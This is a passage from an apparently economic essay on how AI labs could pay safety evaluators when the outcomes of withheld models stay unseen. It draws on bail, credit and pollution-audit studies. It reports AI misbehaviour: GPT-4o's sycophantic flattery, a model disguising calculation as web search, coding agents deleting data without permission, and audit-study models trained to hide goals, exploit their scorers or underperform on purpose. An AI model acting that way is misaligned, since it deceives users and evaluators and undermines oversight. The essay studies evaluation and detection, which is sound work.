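In the running example, the fund pays its adviser 1/6 of the sum at stake if the adviser recommended passing and the return would have been 0. If the fund learns the return on a declined investment only with probability q, it can raise this bonus to 1/(6q) and pay it whenever it sees a return of 0. If q is 1/10, this bonus is 1.67 times the stake. As in Keppo and Li's scheme of forced investments, the larger bonus exactly offsets the smaller chance of receiving it, so average pay stays at 0.10 and the fund keeps 1.10. The bonus for good investments stays at 1/6 because the fund always sees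 those returns.

Unlike random release, this method uses evidence that would have arrived anyway, so nobody has to release a dangerous system to obtain it.

A limit on bonuses weakens the method, but even rare evidence is still worth using if it is unbiased and free. Suppose q is one in twenty and full scaling would require a bonus of 3.33, but the fund can pay at most 1. The fund can pay that maximum whenever it sees a return of 0 on a declined company, and reduce the flat decline fee from 0.10 to 0.06. The bonus for a successful investment then falls from 0.33 to 0.28, and average pay falls from 0.15 to 0.13.

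Both sides must also have a good estimate of q. Suppose the fund sets the decline bonus for one value of q, but the adviser knows the true value is different. If the true value is less than about two-thirds of the assumed one, the adviser expects too little from declining and does best to recommend every company without investigating. If it is more than twice the assumed value, the adviser does best to decline every company. A fund could estimate q closely enough from thousands of start-ups, but the few models that labs are known to have withheld are too small a sample for this. Labs can also change q by deciding what to publish and whether to keep looking.

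### When safe systems are easier to see

The routes give reasons to think that q differs between the two kinds of system, although we have treated it as the same so far. A lab can more easily repair and sell a model whose faults were mild, and rivals are more willing to release something comparable. A model that could cause a disaster may stay unreleased at every lab. In that case, the lab will mostly see outcomes for the rejected systems that were safe.

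Suppose the lab learns the outcome for 10 percent of the unsafe systems it declines and 30 percent of the safe ones. In the running example, an unsafe system has an outcome of 0 three-fifths of the time and a safe one does so one-fifth of the time. The lab therefore pays a bonus for "decline, outcome 0" after

- 0.10 × 3/5 = 6 percent of declined unsafe systems;
- 0.30 × 1/5 = 6 percent of declined safe systems.

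An evaluator who declines a safe system is as likely to collect the bonus as one who declines an unsafe system. The bonus has lost all its incentive value, and making it larger does not help. It works only while

(likelihood ratio of the outcome) × (chance of seeing an unsafe system ÷ chance of seeing a safe one) > 1.

An outcome of 0 is three times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one, so a threefold difference in visibility exactly cancels this evidence. With a larger difference, the bonus would reward evaluators for declining safe systems.

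The contract gets more expensive before it reaches that point. The table gives average pay when the lab wants certainty, knows both probabilities and can pay bonuses of any size.

| How much likelier the lab is to see a safe system | Likelihood ratio of "seen, outcome 0" | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 3 | 0.100 |
| 1.5 times | 2 | 0.110 |
| Twice | 1.5 | 0.121 |
| Three times | 1 | 0.150 |

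In the last row, the lab pays the same amount as it would under the flat decline fee, so the evidence it collected has no value to the lab.

The lab can recover some of that value if safe systems reappear more often than unsafe ones, because a long absence is then evidence that a declined system was unsafe. With the probabilities above, the lab never hears again of 90 percent of the unsafe systems it declines, compared with 70 percent of the safe ones. It could pay the evaluator a bonus of about 0.28 for a very good release and a decline fee of 0.10 only if the declined system never reappears. Average pay would fall from 0.15 to 0.13.

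The scheme offers a saving in theory, but it would give evaluators a reason to oppose a repaired version of a system they had rejected, a trial with partners, or any other step that might bring new evidence. The lab would also have to decide how many years without new evidence were enough.

The bias can run in either direction, which makes it harder to choose between these contracts. Incidents and leaks of alarming test results probably draw attention to unsafe models, while repaired versions and rival products make safe ones more visible. A lab that gets the direction wrong will pay for the wrong advice while believing that its evidence supports the bonus.

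### The same problem in bail and credit

Statisticians call this difficulty the selective labels problem, a name from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A "label" is the outcome an analyst wants to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which ones exist. The problem arises with refused loans and with bail, where a court learns whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a jailed one would have.

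Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the bail version of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them before trial, and about 15 percent of those released failed to appear in court. No such outcome exists for the other 200,000 or so, because they were not released.

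The records of released defendants who look the same on paper may not reliably fill the gap, because judges see things that the files omit, such as a defendant's manner or a family in the courtroom. If judges use that information well, the people they jail are riskier than the people they release with identical files, and the substitute outcomes are too favourable. Similarly, an AI lab's leaders may release one of two models with the same test scores and hold back the other because an engineer saw something worrying. The released model's good record would then be a poor guide to how the withheld model would have behaved.

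Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the algorithm with the strict judge without estimating any unobserved outcomes. In a broader simulation, which did need assumptions about the jailed defendants, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

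The method depends on lenient decisions, random assignment and a great many cases. A lab could assign evaluators to systems at random, but it would still need some decision makers who released systems that others would have withheld. Another lab with a lower bar for release would be a poor substitute for a lenient judge, because the two labs would be judging different models. Each lab also makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, while New York's judges had hundreds of thousands of defendants, and a mistake about any one defendant could do only limited harm.

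## Do the outcomes of released systems show whether the advice was right?

The contract also needs evidence about the systems a lab does release. A venture capital fund can look at its return, but a lab's revenue from a model is weak evidence that the model was safe, since a dangerous model can sell very well. The obvious alternative is to wait and see whether the model does serious harm.

### Why serious harm is a poor measure

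Most models that an evaluator should have rejected would probably never cause a disaster. For a disaster to happen, someone has to try to misuse the model, or the model has to misbehave at a bad moment, and then the safeguards have to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes severe harm as a chain of successful steps, with safeguards all along it. If a filter stops an attack at the last step, the lab sees no harm, and an evaluator who wrongly called the model harmless still collects the bonus.

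Harm can also come long after release. A person who gets a model's help planning an attack may need months or years to carry it out, and by then the product has changed. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates over the following year. If harm had surfaced after the fifth update, the evaluator who approved the original could have blamed a later version.

Even harm that appears quickly and is obvious may be hard to trace to one model. An attacker may have used models from several companies along with a search engine and a textbook. Each lab can see from its logs what its own model wrote, but not whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

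Much of the damage also falls on people outside the lab. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and they may never learn that a model was involved. A lab that judged releases by its own losses would count that release as a success and pay the evaluator for it. The contract should therefore base payment on harm to everyone, although harm to others is the hardest for the lab to detect.

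### What rare harm does to the price of advice

We can calculate the effect on pay by changing the outcomes in the running example. As before, half of all systems are unsafe, and accuracy γ costs the evaluator (γ − 0.5)²/15. Suppose the lab sees only whether a system causes a serious, traceable incident. The probability of one is 5 percent for an unsafe system and 0.5 percent for a safe one. These figures are invented. The lab wants the evaluator to be certain.

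Start with the easy case, in which the lab also learns what declined systems would have done. Let a be the bonus for declining a system that turns out to cause an incident, and b the bonus for recommending one that does not. Each unit of accuracy then earns the evaluator an extra

½ × (0.05 − 0.005)a + ½ × (0.995 − 0.95)b = 0.0225(a + b).

This has to equal 1/15, the marginal cost of accuracy at certainty, so a and b must add up to 2.963. A dollar added to either bonus creates the same incentive, but it costs the lab much less when added to a. The lab pays a after only 5 percent of correct refusals and b after 99.5 percent of correct releases. It should therefore make b as small as it can without tempting the evaluator to decline everything. That gives a = 2.915 and b = 0.048, with average pay of 0.097. About three-quarters of that pay comes from declined systems that turn out to cause an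 incident.

The original three-return example cost 0.100, so rare harm does not make the contract more expensive if the lab can observe the systems it withholds. Keppo and Li's result that two positive payments are enough still holds, although the payments now differ because this example is not symmetric.

If the lab can't observe declined systems, it has to replace *a* with a flat decline fee. The release bonus then provides the whole incentive, so *b* must be 2.963. An evaluator who recommended every system without testing it would expect to earn ½ × (0.95 + 0.995) × 2.963 = 2.881. To make honest work at least as attractive, the lab has to set the fee at 2.848.

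| Recommendation and later event | Pay if the lab observes declined systems | Pay if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decline, incident | 2.915 | 2.848 |
| Decline, no incident | 0 | 2.848 |
| Release, no incident | 0.048 | 2.963 |
| Release, incident | 0 | 0 |
| Average pay | 0.097 | 2.898 |

The evaluator's effort costs 1/60, or about 0.017, in both columns. If one unit is $1 million, as in the earlier example of random release, the lab pays about $97,000 per evaluation when it observes declined systems and $2.9 million when it doesn't.

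### Why the price rises thirtyfold

In this example, an unsafe system is ten times as likely as a safe one to cause an incident, while a safe system is only about 1.05 times as likely as an unsafe one to avoid an incident. An incident is therefore stronger evidence about a system's safety than the absence of one. When the lab observes declined systems, it can use this stronger evidence by paying the evaluator for saying "decline" if the system then causes an incident.

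When the lab doesn't observe withheld systems, it sees only incidents that follow a recommendation to release. These are as informative as incidents that follow a recommendation to withhold, but they count against the evaluator, and limited liability rules out a fine. The lab can only deny the evaluator a bonus. For that to be a large enough penalty, the lab has to promise a very large bonus, and it pays this after nearly every release, including 95 percent of the unsafe ones. The decline fee has to be almost as large, or the evaluator would recommend releasing every system.

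If the lab could fine the evaluator, it could subtract $2.848 million from every payment without changing any incentive. The evaluator would then get nothing for declining, get about $115,000 for a release without an incident, and owe $2.85 million after an incident. Average pay would be $50,000.

For any pair of probabilities that leaves the contract in this form, average pay without observation is

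c′ × (λ + 1)/(λ − 1) + c,

where c is the cost of the work, c′ is its marginal cost at certainty, and λ is the likelihood ratio of "no incident" in favour of a safe system. As harm gets rarer, λ approaches 1 and the first term grows without limit. The next table keeps an incident ten times as likely from an unsafe system and changes only how common incidents are.

| Chance of an incident (unsafe / safe) | Average pay, declined systems observed | Average pay, not observed | Ratio |
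|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 5% | 0.085 | 0.23 | 2.7 |
| 5% / 0.5% | 0.097 | 2.90 | 30 |
| 0.5% / 0.05% | 0.098 | 29.6 | 302 |

So the observability condition matters more when the harm is rarer. One difficulty, which the middle column doesn't show, is that the lab keeps average pay low by offering a bonus that it seldom pays. In the last row, that bonus is almost $30 million.

The contract without observation is also easy to get wrong. The evaluator recommends every system if the fee is below 2.848 and declines every system if it is above 2.915. In the original example, the fee could be anywhere between 0.100 and 0.167. That range is equally wide, but without observation the range is only about 2 percent of the fee.

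The lab would also need to know the incident rates more precisely than anyone can estimate the chance of a rare AI disaster. Suppose it set the fee at 2.88, near the middle of the range, and unsafe systems actually caused incidents 3 percent of the time instead of 5. The evaluator would then do best to skip the tests and recommend every release.

### Are the stakes large enough to make this pay small?

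One could object that $2.9 million is trivial for a company whose release decisions may put billions at risk, and the rates in the example support this objection. Half the systems are unsafe and 5 percent of those cause an incident, so a lab that would otherwise release everything avoids a 2.5 percent chance of an incident for each system evaluated. Ignoring the sales it gives up on declined systems, the lab gains from the contract if an incident would cost it more than about $116 million.

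The objection weakens quickly as harm gets rarer. If incidents are ten times as rare, the evaluator's pay rises about tenfold while the chance of preventing one falls tenfold. An incident then has to cost the lab about $11.8 billion before the contract is worthwhile. If incidents are ten times rarer still, it has to cost about $1.2 trillion. Only the lab's own losses count, and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

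Pay also grows with the amount of work. In the example, the lab pays about $174 for every dollar of effort. If thirty people each did a month's work on a model at the same cost and under the same contract, the lab would pay around $87 million. A board might approve that once for an important model, but it would be unlikely to approve it for every version the lab tests.

The problem is worse if evaluators dislike risk. After finding that a system is safe, the evaluator must choose between a certain $2.85 million for "decline" and a 99.5 percent chance of $2.96 million for "release", with nothing otherwise. The honest answer, "release", is worth $100,000 more on average, but many people would take the certain money. An extra $100,000 matters less to someone who will receive millions either way, which also weakens the incentive to test carefully.

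Delaying the release bonus also raises average pay, from 2.90 to 3.27 if the evaluator values the delayed bonus at 80 percent of its face value. That increase is modest compared with the thirtyfold one, unless evaluators respond to delay as sharply as the loan officers in Cole and colleagues' study did.

Staff turnover is a more awkward problem. If evaluators who leave forfeit their unpaid bonuses, an evaluator who sees more than about a 2 percent chance of leaving before the payment date does better by declining every system and taking the fee. The lab could solve this by letting people keep the bonus after they leave, but it would then owe money for years to former staff who may work for a rival.

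### A fault that appeared within days

Outcomes are far more useful when a fault is common. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

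The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations without anyone trying to provoke it. OpenAI knew the date of the update and still had the earlier version for comparison, so it could easily trace the fault to the update. It was less sure which part of the training was responsible. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the fault together.

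A bonus based on this release could have been settled within a week. The outcome is usually missing when testers have doubts about a model, but OpenAI released this one despite the doubts of some testers. Whenever leaders overrule an evaluator who advises against release, they learn how the system turns out. But they will tend to overrule warnings that look weak, so these outcomes are weak evidence about the warnings they accept.

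The testers would still have had trouble getting paid, because the contract pays for a clear recommendation and a feeling that something is off isn't one. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. If OpenAI had defined a good outcome as favourable ratings in the user trial, it would have rewarded anyone who backed the update. User ratings may also have helped cause the fault, since OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training.

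OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. This gives testers' advice more weight, so careless advice is more harmful.

### Checking a forecast against real use

A lab can also ask for a forecast of how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released in March 2026. Before release, the company took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader then counted the replies that broke a rule or deceived the user. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concluded that the release was unlikely to cause "very significant increases" in such behaviour.

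In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with real conversations. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. But the forecasts included an improvement to the method that OpenAI made after the release, so the comparison did not quite test the numbers in the system card.

The card's broad conclusion held up fairly well, since GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. In 11 of the 20 categories, the detailed forecasts were closer than assuming no change. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8. But on the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming no change.

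The method was better at predicting direction. It correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 large changes across several releases, while OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right about 7.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. An evaluator whose pay depended on that forecast would have lost the bonus even if it had worked carefully, because the error arose mainly from a simulation that did not reproduce the real system closely enough.

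Even so, such evidence could make the contract affordable. Suppose a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies in an acceptable model and 20 times in an unacceptable one. After each release, the lab grades 100,000 replies and pays the release bonus only if it finds fewer than 15 faults. If the faults are independent and the grader is accurate, an acceptable model passes about 92 percent of the time and an unacceptable one about 10 percent. With the costs in the running example, average pay is about 0.10, or $100,000, even though the lab never observes a declined system. When faults are frequent, the lab may therefore need only a flat decline fee.

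The lab and the evaluator would have to agree on the measuring method beforehand and keep it fixed. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI forecast that about 0.056 percent of replies would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy, before any other safeguards. By July it had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts, as it acknowledged in the card for GPT-5.6. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible in future. If an evaluator's bonus had depended on the April forecast, nobody could have determined whether it was due.

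Evaluators outside the company would have even less evidence. OpenAI notes that user conversations are private, so the best evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the lab that built it. Outsiders can run the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but their forecasts would be less accurate. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data.

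None of this covers rare disasters. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour is also hard to measure in real use after release, because the lab has to examine enormous numbers of conversations to find even one case.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large simulation using 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and flagged the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 73 times. That difference is enough to tell the two models apart, but the monitor found no case in either model of the most severe category, misconduct as part of a broader plan.

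Finding zero cases in 54,218 tasks rules out only rates above roughly one in 18,000 at 95 percent confidence, even if the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are independent. A rate just below that would still produce about 55 cases per million tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

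## What could stand in for the missing outcome?

A lab never sees how a withheld system would have behaved, but it can gather other evidence about whether its evaluator was right. A second team can repeat the tests, or the lab can give the evaluator a model with a deliberately planted fault. These proxies for the missing outcome can arrive within weeks, and the lab can collect them whether or not it releases the system.

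### How much noise the contract can bear

In theory, even a very poor proxy can work. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, by Zizhe Xia, considers an employer who can't base pay on the truth but can base it on a signal related to the truth. The paper proves that if there are only two possibilities, such as "safe" and "unsafe", any signal that is even slightly more common in one of them lets the employer induce any feasible investigation. The employer does this by paying a bonus when the recommendation and the signal agree, and the bonus has to be larger when the signal is weaker.

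The next table applies this to the running example, in which half of all systems are unsafe and reaching certainty takes the evaluator 1/60 in effort. The proxy is equally reliable for safe and unsafe systems.

| How often the proxy is right | Bonus when it matches the recommendation | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.20 |
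| 55% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 51% | 3.33 | 1.70 |

Even in the last row, the lab pays less than the 2.90 it had to pay when it could see only whether released systems caused rare incidents. So a mediocre proxy that covers every system can be more useful to the lab than the true outcomes of released systems alone.

With more than two possibilities, the proxy has to distinguish all of them. Suppose a model may be safe, useful to criminals, or prone to exceed its instructions, and the proxy is a month of use by the lab's own staff. The staff's use won't reveal criminal misuse, so no bonus based on that month can make the evaluator investigate misuse. A subtler failure occurs in one of the paper's examples, where the middle of three states produces exactly the same results as an even mixture of the other two. An evaluator paid on such a proxy gains nothing by finding out whether a model is moderately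 dangerous or has an equal chance of being harmless or very dangerous.

### Choosing between two proxies

The paper compares two signals, which the next table recasts as tests that report either a fault or a clean result.

| Test | Faults reported in unsafe systems | Faults reported in safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 20% |

A fault is 2.5 times as likely in an unsafe system as in a safe one under test B, and 2.33 times as likely under test A, so a fault found by test B is slightly stronger evidence that the system is unsafe. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety under test A. Neither test is better by the usual standard for comparing information, but basing pay on test A always costs less.

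The reason is that a bonus for correct recommendations also pays the evaluator for some wrong ones. Suppose the lab pays a bonus for recommending "release" after a clean result, set so that an evaluator who wrongly recommends releasing an unsafe system earns $1 on average. That dollar is rent. To keep this bonus from making "release" more attractive for unsafe systems, the lab adds a bonus for recommending "decline" after a fault, also worth $1 on average when the system is unsafe. Under test A, a clean result is 2.33 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and a fault is 0.43 times as likely. When the system is safe, the evaluator therefore earns an average of $2.33 for "release" and $0.43 for "decline", so a dollar of rent gives the evaluator a $1.90 incentive to recommend release. Under test B, the figures are $1.60 and $0.40, and the incentive is $1.20.

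The same calculation with the two states exchanged gives $1.90 for test A and $1.88 for test B. Each of these amounts is the difference between the likelihood ratios for the test's two results. One proxy is cheaper than another for every task if both of its differences are larger, as they are for test A. In the running example, average pay is 0.117 with test A and 0.129 with test B.

All this assumes that, given the truth, the proxy's errors are independent of the errors in the evaluator's own findings. According to the paper, this is likely if the two sides don't know each other's sources, but in AI testing they often know them. Suppose the proxy is a second team's run of the standard question sets, which gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, and the evaluator can run the same sets in a day with the same result. By recommending whatever the sets show, the evaluator matches the proxy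 every time and earns 0.167. Basing the recommendation on a month of careful work would earn 0.117, less the cost of the effort. The evaluator therefore does better by skipping the careful work, and an evaluator who has already done it does better by ignoring the findings.

### When other people review the first report

A lab's final decision may differ from the evaluator's first recommendation because colleagues review that recommendation before the lab decides. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) asks how an employer can pay the person who wrote the first report once others have revised it.

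A correct first report survives review with probability S, and review corrects a mistaken one with probability R. If the employer rewards a correct final decision, the analyst earns the bonus with probability S after a correct first report and R after a mistaken one, so the incentive to be careful is proportional to S − R. If the employer instead rewards agreement between the first report and the final one, those probabilities are S and 1 − R, so the incentive is proportional to S + R − 1.

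Suppose a lab's review keeps 95 percent of correct reports and repairs 70 percent of mistaken ones. Then S − R is 0.25 and S + R − 1 is 0.65. In the example where a month's testing cost the evaluator $10,000, a bonus of $33,333 was enough if the lab could see whether the advice was right. Under review, the bonus would have to be $133,333 if it were paid for a correct final decision, but only $51,282 if it were paid for agreement.

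Good review therefore makes the final decision a poor basis for the evaluator's pay. If reviewers repaired every mistake, the lab would always decide correctly, and pay based on the decision would reward a lazy evaluator as often as a careful one. Agreement would then be a perfect measure, because only correct reports would pass review unchanged. If reviewers approved everything they received, agreement would be useless as a measure. Agreement is the stronger basis for pay when R is at least one half, provided both measures reward care at all. It is also easier to use, because a lab can't verify a final decision to withhold a system but can always compare two memos.

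The more layers of review there are, the stronger the case for rewarding agreement rather than the right final decision. In a numerical example by Ye, each reviewer sees only the previous recommendation and one new piece of evidence. After one reviewer, rewarding the right final decision gives three times as much incentive as rewarding agreement. From the third reviewer onward, rewarding agreement gives more incentive, and after ten reviewers it gives nearly seven times as much.

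The model leaves out strategic reporting, though. The first report is whatever the investigation produces, and the analyst cannot change it. A real evaluator could choose the recommendation that is more likely to survive. Suppose nine systems in ten are safe, and a test with an accuracy of 0.8 has come back "unsafe". The probability that the system is safe is still 69 percent. With S and R as above, an honest "do not release" would survive half the time and "release" 75 percent of the time, so an evaluator paid for agreement would do better to suppress the warning.

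Ye finds a related problem: when one state is much more likely than the other, paying for agreement can reward conformity with what everyone already believed. The remedy is to set a separate payment for each combination of first and final report, since an unpopular report that survives review may be better evidence of work than a popular one. In this example, the bonus for a surviving "do not release" would have to be between 1.5 and 2.9 times the bonus for a surviving "release". If the ratio is too low, evaluators withhold warnings, and if it is too high, they issue false ones. The lab would need a fair idea of how many of its systems are unsafe to set the ratio.

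### Back-checks and the pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a reformed system.

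The old system worked badly. Factories in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. For one air pollutant, the auditors placed 73 percent of these factories in a narrow band just below the legal limit. Independent teams measured the same chimneys and found only 19 percent there. The auditors reported 7 percent of factories above the limit, while the independent teams found 59 percent.

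The reform changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be repeated. In the second year, average pay stayed the same, but each auditor's pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

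Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better firms. The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

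Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks because they introduced them together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, so they have some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, despite a downward trend. This comparison is not experimental, and another change at the same time could have caused the increase, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus. The differences in pay were also modest, which is encouraging for a lab that doesn't want to promise evaluators large payments.

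AI evaluations are better suited to back-checks than chimney readings are, because the second team can test exactly the same model. A back-check also costs far less than releasing a declined system to see what happens. Suppose a repeat is right 70 percent of the time, has independent errors and costs as much as the first evaluator's effort, about $16,700. If the lab repeats one evaluation in five and pays $833,000 when the repeat supports the recommendation, average pay is about $117,000, and the repeats add $3,300 per evaluation.

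Why should the lab repeat as many as one in five? *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a customer buys text from an AI company and can pay to inspect its quality. In theory, the customer can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment after an inspection, so there is no cheapest contract. A cheapest contract does exist if the customer can't commit to a rate of inspection, or if the company can never receive more after an inspection than it would have without one.

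The second restriction would be expensive for the lab. If the lab paid the evaluator by default and withheld the money only when a back-check contradicted the recommendation, it would still need $833,000 to create the same incentive, but would pay it 94 percent of the time, raising average pay to $783,000. The auditors in Gujarat didn't need such large sums because each took many readings, so checking a sample could reveal a careless auditor. A lab could similarly repeat a fifth of the tests in every evaluation instead of repeating a fifth of the evaluations.

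### What a repeat would miss

A back-check measures how well a test was carried out. In Gujarat, the quality of the testing was nearly the whole problem, because everyone agreed on what to measure and the law set the limit. AI evaluators also have to decide which questions to ask and how much danger an answer implies. A back-check can miss an inadequate test, because both teams can carry it out perfectly.

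An evaluator could pass a back-check by running only standard tests with predictable results. Rare findings are most at risk of going unreported. If a model gives an alarming answer once in two hundred attempts, a second team that makes fifty attempts has only a 22 percent chance of seeing one. That team would probably contradict an evaluator who recommended against release because of the answer, and the evaluator could avoid this by leaving it out of the memo.

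The lab can reduce this risk by checking the evidence as well as the conclusion. The evaluator would hand over the prompts, the settings and the record of the answer, and the second team would check whether this evidence was genuine. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) examines pay for evidence of this kind. An expert reports an initial opinion, then decides which of two states to look for proof of and how hard to look. The best contract pays only for proof, not for the opinion. It rewards proof of either state equally when searching takes little effort, and proof of only one state when searching takes a lot.

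A lab has less choice, because an evaluator can prove that a model will do something dangerous but can't prove that it never will, so the lab would have to reward only proof of danger. It would also have to estimate the risk that remains when a search finds nothing. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe. If a search exposes 90 percent of the unsafe ones, a system in which it finds nothing still has a 9 percent chance of being unsafe. If it exposes only half of the unsafe ones, that chance is 33 percent.

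Such a reward is weakest when the evaluator expects to find nothing. In Zou's model, the expert's effort is proportional to how likely they think the rewarded state is, up to a maximum. An evaluator who gives a system a 5 percent chance of being dangerous would search a tenth as hard as one who gives it a 50 percent chance, so the lab would learn little if that evaluator reported nothing. The evaluator could also collect rewards for dramatic but unimportant faults, so the lab would have to decide in advance which faults matter. Even a genuine proof shows only what the model can do under test, not the harm that a release would cause.

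### Systems with planted flaws

A lab can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, include it among the models awaiting evaluation without telling the evaluator, and pay according to whether the evaluator finds the flaw. The lab knows the right answer for this model because it created the flaw. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

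This restores the observability condition for the planted systems. If one system in ten is a plant or a known clean control, and the evaluator can't tell which, the lab can pay only on those and make the bonus ten times as large. In the running example, the bonus would be 0.67 and average pay would be 0.067. The threshold contract cost more, 0.10, even when the fund could see every return, because a return is imperfect evidence about a company and the lab knows for certain what it planted.

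Researchers have already shown that people can find such flaws. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored it, and trained the model to conceal this. Three of four teams of investigators found the objective without knowing what they were looking for, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

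Exercises with people are hard to repeat, because participants who have learned the answer can't take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger collection of models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate it. They gave 14 behaviours to copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

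The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and in most runs had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With conversation alone it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the easiest group of models, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time averaged over the tools, and 87 percent with the best tool. On the hardest group, the average was 22 percent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A stronger agent would probably find more, but a lab that planted all its flaws in the same way could still reward evaluators for having the right tool for that method.

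An evaluator could earn the bonus without giving better advice. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant faults leaves recognisable traces inside a model, and natural faults may be more diffuse. An evaluator who learned to recognise these traces could work hard only on the systems that had them. The lab would have to vary its methods and keep them secret from the evaluators, which is awkward if they are also its experts on model behaviour.

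Clean controls are harder to produce than flawed ones. The original model in AuditBench had its own quirks, so an investigator could report a real flaw that nobody had planted and be marked wrong. The lab can partly avoid this problem by paying for a correct description of the planted flaw instead of a verdict of "unsafe". It would then have to limit the number of guesses, because an evaluator who submitted a long list of common flaws would often include the right one.

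Planted flaws measure an evaluator's ability to find a known kind of problem, but they don't measure real harm. An evaluator who can discover a secret loyalty may not know whether a model's knowledge of biology would help a terrorist. Still, planted flaws would be useful even to a lab that didn't base pay on them. Ye suggests estimating S and R from cases in which the truth eventually emerges, and planted flaws could supply such cases. The lab could send systems with planted flaws through its whole review and count how often reviewers caught what the first evaluator had missed.

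### Outside evaluators who use the same tools

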